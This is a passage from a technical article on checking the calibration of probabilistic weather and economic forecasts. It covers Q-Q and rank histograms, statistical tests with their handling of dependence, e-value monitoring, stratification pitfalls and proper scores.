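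Gneiting and colleagues plot the difference between the two quantiles against the cumulative probability, so a good result is a line near zero. If the difference rises from negative to positive, the pooled forecasts are too spread out.

When the forecasts are on the vertical axis, most features of a Q-Q plot mean the opposite of what they mean in a normal-score plot, where the vertical axis shows the outcomes relative to the forecasts.

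| Feature | Normal-score plot | Pooled Q-Q plot |
|---|---|---|
| Line above the diagonal and parallel to it | Forecasts too low | Forecasts too high |
| Slope above 1 | Forecast distributions too narrow for the errors | Pooled forecasts too variable |
| Left end down, right end up | Forecast tails too light | Pooled forecast tails too heavy |
| Both ends curve upwards | Outcomes more skewed to high values than forecast | Pooled forecasts more skewed to high values than the observations |

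The entries for slope also refer to different kinds of spread. The entry for the normal-score plot refers to the uncertainty in each forecast, and the entry for the pooled plot refers to the whole range of values forecast over a season or several years.

Pooling discards the link between each forecast and its outcome. Shuffling a year of forecasts among the dates, so that January's forecasts were paired with July's outcomes, would leave the pooled Q-Q plot unchanged.

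### A useless forecast with a perfect plot

The earlier forecaster reads the standard normal signal μ with the wrong sign, and so issues N(−μ, 1) when the outcome follows N(μ, 1). The pooled Q-Q plot still lies exactly on the diagonal, because the outcomes and the pooled forecasts both follow N(0, 2).

The normal-score plot shows the problem. The score is Y − (−μ) = Y + μ. Y is μ plus an independent error with variance 1, so the score is 2μ plus that error, and its variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The plot is therefore a straight line with slope √5 ≈ 2.24 instead of 1. In the histogram, 28% of cases fall in each outer tenth.

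Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the forecasts are too narrow and multiply their standard deviation by √5. The new forecast, N(−μ, 5), has standard normal scores, so the normal-score plot is now on the diagonal although the sign is still wrong. The pooled Q-Q plot, which was on the diagonal for the original forecast, now has slope √3, or about 1.73, because the pooled forecasts have variance 1 + 5 = 6 while the outcomes have variance 2.

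Milder faults can also cancel in the pooled distribution. Gneiting and Resin describe a lopsided forecaster who reads the signal correctly but moves some probability from one side of μ to the other, choosing the direction at random each day. The pooled distribution is still exactly right because the shifts balance out, but the PIT values are not uniform. If the favoured side gets 75% of the probability, a third of the PIT values fall below 0.25 and another third above 0.75.

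### Ten-member forecasts at 90 American stations

Marzban, Wang and colleagues applied pooled quantiles to real ensembles in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms* (2011). They used two-day forecasts of temperature and wind speed from a ten-member ensemble at 90 weather stations across the United States. The forecasts started every five days from 1987 to 2005, which gave 1,387 cases.

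A residual Q-Q plot shows the forecast quantile minus the observed quantile, plotted against the observed quantile. A perfect result is a horizontal line at zero. Bias shifts the line up or down, and forecasts that vary too much over the years give it a positive slope. If their standard deviation is 10% too large, for example, the slope is 0.1. An error of one or two degrees is hard to see on an ordinary Q-Q plot that covers 50 °C, but easy to see on a residual plot.

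Each member had its own curve, which pooled data only over time. This suits an ensemble whose members use different versions of the model's physics, since one version may be better than another. At Buffalo, for example, most of the temperature curves were roughly horizontal but offset from zero, while one member's curve lay on the zero line. At San Francisco, the ten curves almost coincided, so the members shared the same errors.

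Few stations had straight, level temperature curves, and even good ones such as Raleigh-Durham had errors at the extremes. Many north-western stations had negative slopes, meaning that forecast temperatures varied too little over the years, and often also had a cold bias. North-eastern stations mostly had only a cold bias. At Billings, Montana, the forecasts had lighter tails than the observations, and at Dallas–Fort Worth most members were too skewed towards high temperatures. At Los Angeles, the temperature forecasts varied too much and the wind forecasts too little.

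Measurement errors affect Q-Q plots too, as Marzban and colleagues point out, but usually less than they affect rank histograms. If a station's temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 °C over the year, a thermometer error of 0.5 °C increases the observed standard deviation by only 0.2%.

The rank histograms were much more alike. Nearly all the temperature histograms were U-shaped, with a slope that indicated a cold bias. Marzban and colleagues then rescaled every member to have the same mean and variance over time as the observations, which removes any shift or overall slope from the residual Q-Q plots. All 90 rank histograms were still U-shaped, so the cause had to be how the members related to the outcome on each day. The members resembled one another more than they resembled the observation, though measurement error may have contributed to the U shape.

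### Too narrow and too wide at once

In *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010), an earlier version of the work, Marzban and colleagues concluded that forecasters should abandon rank histograms in favour of residual Q-Q plots. They withdrew this advice in the 2011 paper, writing "That conclusion is false". They had treated the rank histogram as a faulty measure of variation over time, but it reflects the spread of the ensemble on each day. They credited the correction to Wilks, whose *On the Reliability of the Rank Histogram* appeared in the same issue of the journal.

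*Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) uses the terms climatological reliability and ensemble variance reliability for a distinction that goes back to Johnson and Bowler (2009). An ensemble has climatological reliability if its members vary as much over many cases as the truth does. It has ensemble variance reliability if the average spread of the members around their mean matches the typical error of that mean. An ensemble can meet both conditions and still be unreliable within particular groups of cases.

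In one simulation by Marzban and colleagues, the two kinds of spread appear to conflict. The truth has variance 1 over time, and each member has variance 4. The correlation is 0.9 between any two members and between each member and the truth. A pooled Q-Q plot has slope 2, which shows that the members vary too much over time. But the variance of the members around their own mean on a given day is only 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4, while the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is about 1. The rank histogram is therefore U-shaped, which normally suggests that the ensemble is too narrow.

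Both diagnoses are correct, because the members exaggerate every departure from normal. When the ensemble mean is 3 units above normal, the truth is on average only 1.5 units above, so it usually falls below most of the members.

Wilks called this ensemble underdispersive, which suggests adding spread, but Dirkson and Buehner argue that this is the wrong remedy. Halving every member's departure from normal fully calibrates the forecasts by making the ensemble mean more accurate and reducing the spread. The mean squared error falls from about 1 to about 0.1, and the variance around the ensemble mean falls from 0.4 to 0.1. When Dirkson and Buehner instead added random noise to the members until the spread matched the error, the rank histogram became flat, but the variance of each member over time rose from 4 to about 4.6. A pooled Q-Q plot would have revealed this problem, because its slope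 would have increased from 2 to 2.14.

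## How far from flat must a plot be to count as evidence?

Even calibrated forecasts produce an uneven histogram when the archive is finite. The percentages in the earlier table of shapes are averages over an unlimited number of cases, and the bars of a real histogram scatter around them. An analyst therefore has to know how much unevenness chance alone would produce.

### Chance variation in the bars

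If the forecasts are calibrated and 1,000 independent cases go into ten equal bins, each case has a 10% chance of landing in a given bin. The count in that bin then follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so it lies between 81 and 119 roughly 95% of the time. With only 100 cases, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so a bar 50% above or below its expected height is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

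The more bars a histogram has, the more likely it also is that at least one looks odd by chance. If each bar has a 5% chance of falling outside its own range, at least one does so in about 40% of calibrated histograms with ten bars and about two thirds of those with 21. To keep the overall rate near 5% with ten bars, the analyst has to widen each range to 2.8 standard deviations on either side of the expected count, or 73 to 127 in this example.

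Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, suggests replacing each count with the binomial probability of getting a lower count. A count of 120 then appears as 0.98, and a count of 100 as about 0.5. The reader can judge each bar without knowing the size of the archive.

### A slope that the chi-squared test misses

The chi-squared test combines all the bars into one number. If b₁, ..., b_J are the counts in J bins and e₁, ..., e_J are the counts expected under calibration, the statistic is

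X² = Σ (b_j − e_j)²/e_j.

If the forecasts are calibrated and the cases are independent, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten bins, X² then averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 5% of the time. *Testing uniformity*, in the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, describes the chi-squared test as simple but not very powerful.

The chi-squared statistic X² can miss a pattern in the histogram because it ignores the order of the bins. Consider 1,000 cases with counts of 118, 114, 110, 106, 102, 98, 94, 90, 86 and 82. The bars fall steadily from left to right, as they do when forecasts are too high. X² is 13.2, and calibrated forecasts would give a value at least this large about 15% of the time, so the test does not reject calibration. Shuffling the bars would remove the pattern that points to a bias but leave X² at 13.2. Bröcker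 warns that tilted and U-shaped histograms can pass such a test for this reason.

Jolliffe and Primo published a remedy in 2008, and RDocumentation's *SpecsVerification (version 0.5-3)* describes an R package that implements it. The method separates out the parts of X² that come from a straight slope and from a U or dome shape. To measure the slope with equal bins, one divides each bar's deviation from the expected count by the square root of that count, multiplies by a weight that rises steadily from the first bin to the last, and adds up the results. The weights are chosen to sum to zero and their squares to sum to one, so the square of the total follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the example, the slope accounts for all of the 13.2, and chance would produce a slope that strong about three times in 10,000. The chi-squared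 test did not detect the slope because its threshold allows for nine independent kinds of unevenness, and only one was present.

### Choosing the number of bins

Many people judge a histogram by eye, and their judgment depends on the number of bins. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, asked more than 15 statisticians to label 432 histograms as uniform or not. He measured unevenness by averaging (h − 1)² over the bins, where h is a bar's height divided by the height it would have in a flat histogram. A rule that labels every histogram with an average above 0.1 as non-uniform agreed with the statisticians four times out of five.

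Heinrich then worked out how often this rule would reject calibrated forecasts. With 100 cases, the rate is about 5% for five bins, 10% for six and 33% for nine. With 50 cases, two, three and five bins give roughly the same three rates. He advises against using only two bins, because they cannot reveal an error of spread. Three bins are enough to show a slope, a U or a dome, and he sees little reason to use more than about ten. Histograms usually have one bin per rank, which means 51 bins for a 50-member ensemble.

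In a large archive, by contrast, a fixed limit can leave real miscalibration undetected. Heinrich's measure multiplied by the number of cases equals X², so a limit of 0.1 corresponds to an X² of 10 with 100 cases and 100 with 1,000 cases. The sloping example scores only 0.013, and most viewers would probably call it flat. A viewer applying this limit could miss a bias of about 0.3 standard deviations, however many cases there were.

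Merging ranks can help the chi-squared test detect a slope, although Heinrich recommends using the original ranks for formal tests because merging discards information. Merging the ten sloping bars into five gives an X² of 12.8 with four degrees of freedom, which a calibrated forecast would exceed by chance only 1.2% of the time. Merging removes five of the nine degrees of freedom, and the random variation they contribute, but almost none of the slope.

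Merging ranks can also create a false pattern. A 20-member ensemble has 21 ranks, which do not divide evenly into ten bins. If nine bins take two ranks each and one takes three, a calibrated forecast would on average put about 143 of 1,000 cases in the large bin and 95 in each of the others, creating a spike. To avoid this, Heinrich places each case at random within its rank's share of the scale, much as the randomised PIT does for dry days. The analyst can then use any number of bins, including the same number for ensembles of different sizes. Random placement is unnecessary if the ranks divide evenly. Bröcker, for example, put the 51 ranks of a 50-member ensemble into 17 bins of three. For a formal test, the analyst can also keep unequal bins and adjust the expected counts to match, as the Stan documentation describes.

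### Bands for cumulative and Q-Q plots

A cumulative plot or PIT Q-Q plot avoids bins but needs a band around the diagonal. Among N independent uniform PIT values, the number at or below z is binomial with mean Nz. With 1,000 cases, the share at or below 0.5 lies between 46.9% and 53.1% in 95% of samples. Repeating this calculation for every z gives a pointwise band, which is correct for any one z chosen in advance. However, the curve leaves the band somewhere in far more than 5% of samples. A simultaneous 95% band contains the entire curve in 95% of samples.

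The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. At the 5% level, its limit is about 1.36/√N, or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases. The resulting simultaneous band has the same width everywhere, which makes it far too wide at the ends. For example, 1% of PIT values should fall below 0.01, but with 1,000 cases the band allows up to 5.3%.

*Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) presents a four-step simulation method for constructing a simultaneous band that narrows towards the ends.

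1. Draw many samples of N uniform numbers, and calculate the cumulative curve of each.
2. At each point of a curve, find the binomial probability of a value at least as extreme. Record twice the smallest of these probabilities for the curve.
3. Find the level γ that 5% of the recorded numbers fall below.
4. Draw pointwise bands that each have coverage 1 − γ instead of 95%.

The band also works for ensemble ranks if the analyst evaluates the curve only at the boundaries between ranks. For large samples, Säilynoja and colleagues recommend subtracting the diagonal from the curve, because the band is otherwise too narrow to see clearly. They use one sample of 250 values to show why the choice of plot matters. In a histogram with 20 bins, every bar stays within its own 95% limits. With 50 bins, some bars fall outside their limits, but at least one of 50 is likely to do so by chance. The cumulative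 curve of the same values stays inside its simultaneous band.

On a normal-score plot, the lowest of 1,000 scores falls between about −4.1 and −2.7 in 95% of calibrated samples, while the middle score falls between −0.08 and 0.08. One extreme point far from the line is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the tail.

### When cases are not independent

All these limits assume independent cases, but forecasts made several days ahead overlap. If an unforeseeable warm spell arrives next week, the ten-day forecasts issued this week may all be too cold, and their PIT values will be high together. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, allow for this by defining forecasts h steps ahead as calibrated over time if each PIT value is uniform given those already known when the forecast was issued. PIT values less than h steps apart can therefore depend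 on each other.

Dependence reduces the amount of information in the archive. Suppose that the correlation between values is 0.7 one step apart, 0.7² two steps apart and so on. The average of 1,000 such values varies as much as the average of

1,000 × (1 − 0.7)/(1 + 0.7) ≈ 176

independent ones. A test for a slope that assumed 1,000 independent cases would reject calibrated forecasts about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

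Marzban and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated series of length 1,000 and an autocorrelation of 0.7. Although the forecasts and observations came from the same distribution, one rank histogram had a pronounced slope, which an analyst would normally read as bias. They describe this example as somewhat extreme. When they repeated the simulation 20 times and plotted the spread of each bar's height, the results were consistent with a flat histogram. Autocorrelation had changed how far the bars deviated together from their average height, but not the average itself.

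A weather service has only one archive and can't rerun the same period to get 20. The block bootstrap simulates additional archives by resampling blocks of the existing one.

1. Cut the archive into blocks of consecutive cases, long enough for different blocks to be nearly independent.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new archive is as long as the original.
3. Calculate the rank histogram of the new archive.
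4. Repeat many times, and draw the range of heights that each bar takes.

An ordinary bootstrap, which draws single cases, would break up the runs of similar ranks and make the ranges too narrow. For their 19 years of American station forecasts, Marzban and colleagues used blocks of one season, about three months, which gives about 76 blocks for 1,387 cases. They found that the block length made little difference. The block bootstrap becomes unreliable when the archive contains only a few blocks.

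Autocorrelation-robust moment tests deal with the same problem by a formula. A uniform PIT value Z has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so the averages of Z − 1/2 and (Z − 1/2)² − 1/12 should both be near zero. The first responds to bias and the second to errors of spread. To test the first, the analyst estimates

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + ... + γ_L),

where γ₀ is the variance of the PIT values and γ_k is their covariance k steps apart. The statistic is N times the squared average of Z − 1/2, divided by V, and it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time if the forecasts are calibrated. For perfect forecasts h steps ahead, the covariances vanish from lag h onwards, so L can be h − 1. If 1,000 PIT values average 0.52, a test that assumes independence gives a p-value of 3%. With the autocorrelation in the earlier example, the p-value is about 36%.

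Neighbouring places raise the same difficulty. Allen and colleagues pool 1,056 grid points over 1,045 European wind forecasts, which makes 1.1 million ranks. If those ranks were independent, chance would move each of the 12 bars by only about 0.03 percentage points. But the grid points are about 25 km apart and share the same weather. If every point on a map had the same rank, the archive would count as only 1,045 cases and the figure would be 0.9 points. The actual figure is between these two. Heinrich cautions that pooling grid points can rule out formal tests of uniformity. One way around this is a block bootstrap that keeps all the grid points for each date together.

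### Testing month after month

Forecasting centres keep checking their forecasts as new observations arrive, which invalidates ordinary p-values. An analyst who tests for bias at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing only once, at the end of a fixed period, avoids this problem, but Arnold and colleagues point out that a bias may change direction halfway through and leave a nearly flat histogram.

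Their solution uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so a large value is evidence against calibration. For an ensemble with M members, it is

E = (M + 1)p(R),

where R is the rank of the outcome and p(r) is a probability that the analyst assigns to each rank before the outcome arrives. Under calibration every rank has probability 1/(M + 1), so the expected value of E is the sum of the p(r), which is 1.

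This works like a bet at fair odds. Suppose earlier ranks of the five-member Aldham ensemble suggest a U shape, so the analyst assigns probability 0.3 to each outer rank and 0.1 to each of the four inner ones. An outcome outside the ensemble's range multiplies the stake by 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, and an outcome inside it multiplies the stake by 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the ensemble is calibrated, a third of outcomes fall outside the range, so the average multiplier is 1.

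The running product e_t = E₁ × E₂ × ... × E_t is the analyst's capital after t bets. If one-step-ahead forecasts are calibrated, the probability that this product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The analyst can therefore check the product after every case and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20, or at the 1% level when it reaches 100. If 60% of outcomes fell outside the Aldham ensemble's range, the product would typically grow by 16% per case and reach 20 after about 20 cases.

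A poor choice of p makes the test weak but never invalid. Arnold and colleagues re-estimate p after each case within the beta-binomial family, whose two parameters allow slopes, U shapes and domes. For PIT values, they use a beta density in the same way. They set the first ten e-values to 1 while the estimates settle. Using the observed frequency of every rank would allow any shape, but they expect this to need far more cases for ensembles of 20 or 50 members.

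Forecasts h steps ahead need an adjustment because their outcomes overlap. The analyst splits the cases into h sequences, so that with h = 3 the first sequence has cases 1, 4, 7, and so on. The test statistic is the average of the h running products, and the threshold rises from 1/α to e·ln(h)/α, where e here is the constant 2.718. At the 5% level, the threshold is 60 for h = 3 and 135 for h = 12. The test also loses power because it is fitted separately in each sequence, using only a fraction of the cases.

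Checking several histograms creates another multiple-testing problem. Testing calibrated forecasts at 90 stations at the 5% level would produce four or five false alarms on average. Allen and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the threshold by the number of histograms. With seven histograms, the threshold for a one-step forecast rises from 20 to 140. They note that more powerful corrections exist.

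### Inflation forecasts in three economies

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied e-values to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They compared nine models at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The models ranged from a forecast of no change to Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict about 20 economic series together. They first fitted each model to the first 40% of the data, then re-estimated it every month. This left 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area.

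Grob and colleagues treated a running product of about 100 as a clear rejection for one-month forecasts. For comparison, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the PIT values from the whole period. The table shows some of the one-month results.

| Model | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Highest running product |
|---|---|---|
| US, autoregressive model | 0.26 | 18,000 |
| US, three Bayesian vector autoregressions | 0.31 to 0.40 | above 10²² |
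| US, random forest | below 0.001 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Euro area, autoregressive model | 0.52 | 200 |
| Euro area, dynamic factor model | 0.82 | 19 million |
| Switzerland, autoregressive model | 0.11 | 1.4 |

The running products also showed when calibration failed. The products for the US vector autoregressions rose sharply during the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when the forecasts were too narrow. The product for the euro-area dynamic factor model, which condenses the economic series into a few common factors, stayed near 1 until late 2022. It then climbed quickly because the forecasts understated the uncertainty during the inflation surge.

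Continuous monitoring may explain only part of the difference between the two tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak in the tails, where narrow forecasts fail, whereas the beta distributions can fit a U shape directly. A full-sample test designed to detect errors in spread might also have caught some of these failures.

At longer horizons, the tests sometimes disagreed in the other direction. For US no-change forecasts 12 months ahead, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was 0.003, but the running product peaked at 40, well short of the threshold. Neither result is conclusive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is probably too small, because the test assumes independence and successive 12-month forecasts overlap by 11 months. The e-value test required splitting the US forecasts into 12 sequences of fewer than 40 cases each.

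Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models were often the best calibrated. The Swiss results support this, since the products for the autoregressive and no-change models did not exceed 6 at any horizon. In the US and the euro area, however, the products for both models exceeded 100 at one month. A Bonferroni correction for all 108 combinations of model, horizon and economy in the study would raise the one-month threshold from 100 to 10,800. The US autoregressive model would still fail, but the euro-area autoregressive model would not.

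The US dynamic factor model shows why a falling product is hard to interpret. Its one-month forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, and the product rose to 97,000. They were too narrow in the early 2000s, but the product fell because the bets still favoured outcomes near the middle of the forecast distribution. The histogram for the whole period looked roughly flat.

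## How can a bad forecast produce a flat histogram?

A PIT histogram pools all its cases, so errors that push PIT values in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for the US dynamic factor model of inflation. Hamill constructed an artificial example of this in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, and Gneiting and colleagues later based a simulation on it.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

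The simulation covers 10,000 days. As in the earlier examples, each day has a new signal μ drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the outcome follows N(μ, 1).

| Forecaster | Forecast on a day with signal μ |
|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 at random |
| Hamill's | N(μ + 0.5, 1), N(μ − 0.5, 1) or N(μ, 1.69) at random |

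Gneiting and colleagues describe Hamill's forecaster as a master who assigns each day's forecast to one of three students, whose forecasts are all flawed. The histograms of the four forecasters they compare, including Hamill's, all look flat with 20 bins. The forecasters' 90% prediction intervals contain between 89.5% and 90.7% of the outcomes.

The ideal forecaster's PIT values are uniform for every value of the signal μ. The climatological forecaster's are uniform only when pooled over all values of μ, because the pooled outcomes follow N(0, 2), the distribution this forecaster issues every day. Its PIT values exceed 0.9 on 21% of days when μ = 1, but on only 0.2% of days when μ = −1.

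The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. Measure everything from μ, and let x be the p quantile of the forecast on a day when τ = +1. By the definition of the mixture,

p = [Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]/2.

The forecast for τ = −1 has the same shape but lies one unit lower, so its p quantile is x − 1. The outcome falls below the p quantile with probability Φ(x) when τ = 1 and Φ(x − 1) when τ = −1. These two probabilities average to p. For p = 0.1, they are 17.4% and 2.6%. Gneiting and Resin note that the errors cancel in the same way for an offset of any size.

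For Hamill's forecaster, the share of PIT values at or below p is

[Φ(z + 0.5) + Φ(z − 0.5) + Φ(1.3z)]/3, where z = Φ⁻¹(p).

At p = 0.1 the three terms are 21.7%, 3.7% and 4.8%, which average 10.1%. Too many outcomes fall in the tails of the two biased students' forecasts taken together, and too few fall in the tails of the wide forecasts. These errors nearly cancel, and Gneiting and colleagues report that the share never differs from p by more than 0.0032. With 10,000 cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects uniformity only if the difference exceeds 0.0136. This threshold doesn't fall to 0.0032 until there are about 180,000 cases.

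A pooled Q-Q plot would show that both sets of pooled forecasts are too spread out. Their variance is 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's, while the outcomes have variance 2. However, a forecast can pass both the histogram and Q-Q checks and still be wrong. Gneiting and Resin give an example with three possible outcomes and three equally common forecasts.

| Forecast probabilities | True probabilities |
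|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each outcome has an average probability of one third in both columns, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. The randomised PIT values are also exactly uniform. But when the forecaster gives the middle outcome a 50% chance, it happens 80% of the time.

### Errors of spread that cancel

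Forecasts can also have the right centre every day and the wrong spread every day. Suppose the forecast standard deviation is 0.8 times the right value in half the cases and 1.25 times the right value in the other half. The share of PIT values at or below p is then

[Φ(0.8z) + Φ(1.25z)]/2.

With the narrow forecasts, 15.3% of cases fall in each of the two outermost bins, and with the wide ones, 5.5% do. In the pooled histogram, each of the ten bins holds about 9.5% to 10.4% of cases. With 1,000 independent cases, the chi-squared statistic would average about 10, compared with 9 for calibrated forecasts, so the test would rarely detect the problem.

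Even though the histogram is flat, an 80% prediction interval contains the outcome 69% of the time when the forecast is too narrow and 89% of the time when it is too wide. Someone who uses the forecasts only in one kind of situation, such as storms, may always get the ones that are too narrow.

### A U shape without a lack of spread

Biases that change sign between cases can look like a lack of spread. Suppose a forecast always has the right spread, but its mean is one standard deviation too high in winter and one too low in summer. In winter, 39% of PIT values fall below 0.1 and 1% above 0.9. In summer these figures are reversed. Over the whole year, 20% of PIT values fall in each outer tenth of the histogram, the same as for unbiased forecasts with about two thirds of the right spread.

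The two diagnoses lead to different corrections. If the true standard deviation is 1, the seasonal forecaster's average continuous ranked probability score is 0.835 (lower is better). Multiplying the forecast standard deviation by √2 makes the histogram much flatter, with 8.7% to 11.4% in each tenth, but reduces the score only to 0.808. Removing the bias in each season reduces it to 0.564.

### Splitting the cases

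A separate histogram for each season would show the two biases, one as a downward slope and the other as an upward one. Analysts also split cases by weather regime, terrain, or the centre or spread of the forecast. For example, *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) has separate rank histograms for places above and below 200 metres, because a histogram for the whole area could hide biases that depend on terrain.

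Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, examined five-day ECMWF temperature forecasts at six European stations. They used 50-member ensembles from four winters, which gave 361 days per station, and split each station's cases into thirds, once by temperature and once by forecast wind speed.

At Slatina in Romania, the pooled histogram was U-shaped. Splitting the data by wind speed showed that the forecasts were too cold in light winds and slightly too warm in stronger winds, so at least part of the U shape came from opposing biases. At Salla in Finland, the pooled histogram indicated a warm bias, which occurred only in cold weather.

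At Beauvais in France, the pooled histogram looked flat and a test gave a p-value of 23%. Splitting the cases by temperature gave a p-value of about 1%, and the forecasts appeared too cold in the warmest third of cases. Splitting by wind speed gave a p-value of 15%. The temperature result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because Bröcker and Bouallègue tried two splits at each of six stations.

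Splitting also leaves fewer cases in each histogram, about 120 in this study. Three histograms of 51 ranks have 153 bars, and a test that allows for overlapping forecasts would have to estimate more than 11,000 covariances between the bars. Bröcker and Bouallègue therefore reduced each histogram to two numbers, one for its slope and one for its U or dome shape.

Splitting forecasts by the wrong variable may reveal only some of the faults. Splitting Hamill's forecasts by their spread separates out the student who issues wide forecasts, and that student's histogram is dome-shaped. The other two students' forecasts remain in one group, with 12.7% of cases in each outer tenth of the histogram. This mild U shape suggests that their forecasts are too narrow, although their spread is exactly right.

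*Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2022) gives a method that doesn't require choosing groups. For the 0.9 quantile, it works as follows.

1. Sort the cases by the value of the forecast's 0.9 quantile, from lowest to highest.
2. Start a running total at zero. Add 0.1 for each outcome at or below its quantile, and subtract 0.9 for each outcome above it.
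3. Find the total's greatest distance from zero, and divide by √(0.09n), where n is the number of cases.

If the forecasts are calibrated, the result exceeds 2.24 about 5% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the test therefore rejects calibration when the total is more than about 21 from zero. A forecast with the right overall number of exceedances can still fail the test if most of them occur when the forecast quantile is high. The method applies only to forecasts one step ahead, and it checks one quantile at a time.

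### How a split can create a false pattern

*Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) shows with simulations and mathematical arguments that splitting forecasts by a feature of the ensemble can make a perfect ensemble look faulty.

If the two members of an ensemble and the outcome are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the outcome should fall between the members a third of the time. If we then split the cases into halves by the gap between the members, the outcome falls between them only 15% of the time in the half with small gaps, which gives a U-shaped histogram. In the half with large gaps it falls between them 52% of the time, which gives a dome. The true spread never changed and the gaps differed only by chance, but an analyst might conclude from these shapes that the forecaster exaggerates day-to-day changes in uncertainty.

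The same thing happens when the analyst selects cases by their ensemble mean. Suppose 50 members and the outcome all come from one unchanging distribution. In the third of cases with the highest ensemble means, the forecasts look too high by 0.15 standard deviations, because the members in those cases happened to be high. The effect is smaller when real changes in the weather account for most of the variation in the ensemble mean.

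One remedy is to calculate the feature from all M + 1 values, including the outcome, as Bröcker and Bouallègue did for their temperature split. Swapping the outcome with a member then leaves the case in the same group, so every rank remains equally likely. Another is to split the cases by something known independently of the random draws, such as the season or the latest observation. An auto-calibrated predictive distribution doesn't have this problem, but even a perfect ensemble is not auto-calibrated.

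### Checks that depend on the inputs

An analyst can check whether PIT values are uniform for every combination of the inputs available to the forecaster, such as pressure, wind direction and time of year, instead of splitting by one variable. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) proves two results that explain why this check is stronger. If a forecaster uses only some of the information in the inputs, but issues the right distribution given that information, the pooled PIT values are uniform. The climatological forecaster, who uses none of the information, is the extreme case. But PIT values are uniform at every value x of the inputs only if the forecast is the true distribution given x.

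An archive rarely contains more than one case with exactly the same inputs, so Zhao and colleagues estimate the local distribution of PIT values by regression. For a level α, they record a 1 if the PIT value is below α and a 0 otherwise. They then use the inputs to predict this number, which gives an estimate of

r(α, x) = P(PIT value < α | x).

A correct forecast has r(α, x) = α for every α and x. The test statistic at x is the average of (r − α)² over a grid of levels. Repeating the regression many times with random uniform numbers in place of the PIT values shows how large the statistic would be by chance. Plotting r against α shows the kind of error at x, much as a cumulative PIT plot does for a whole archive.

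For the climatological forecaster with the signal μ as input,

r(α, μ) = Φ(√2·Φ⁻¹(α) − μ).

When μ = 1, only 16% of PIT values are below 0.5. When μ = −1, 84% are.

The local distribution can also correct the forecast. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) replaces F(y) with r(F(y), x). For the climatological forecaster, F(y) = Φ(y/√2), so the corrected forecast is Φ(y − μ), which is the ideal forecast. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (Kock, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar correction using the PIT values of the cases with the most similar inputs.

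These checks can't detect dependence on a variable that nobody recorded, and a regression that smooths too much will average opposing errors together again. Mackay, Richards and Jonathan (2026), in *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models*, point out that dividing the inputs into regions soon produces more plots than anyone can inspect, so they put the results for many regions on a common scale in one plot. Pion and Vazquez test only averages over the inputs, because each input in their problem has a single fixed outcome, and one outcome cannot refute a forecast that gives every interval some probability.

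Conditioning on inputs also tests whether the forecaster used all the available information, so an auto-calibrated forecaster can fail such a check. Resin and colleagues leave these checks out of their hierarchy of calibration because, under Dawid's principle, an evaluator may use only the forecasts and outcomes.

### Sharpness and proper scores

Among forecasters with flat histograms, the width of the prediction intervals shows who is more precise. A proper score can rank them too. The expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a forecast F is

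E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where Y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from F. If F is normal with standard deviation σ and is correct, both differences follow N(0, 2σ²), whose average absolute value is 2σ/√π. The expected score is therefore σ/√π, which is 0.564 for the ideal forecaster. The climatological forecaster has σ = √2 and an expected score of 0.798.

| Forecaster | Average width of 90% interval | Expected CRPS |
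|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 0.564 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 0.614 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 0.632 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 0.798 |

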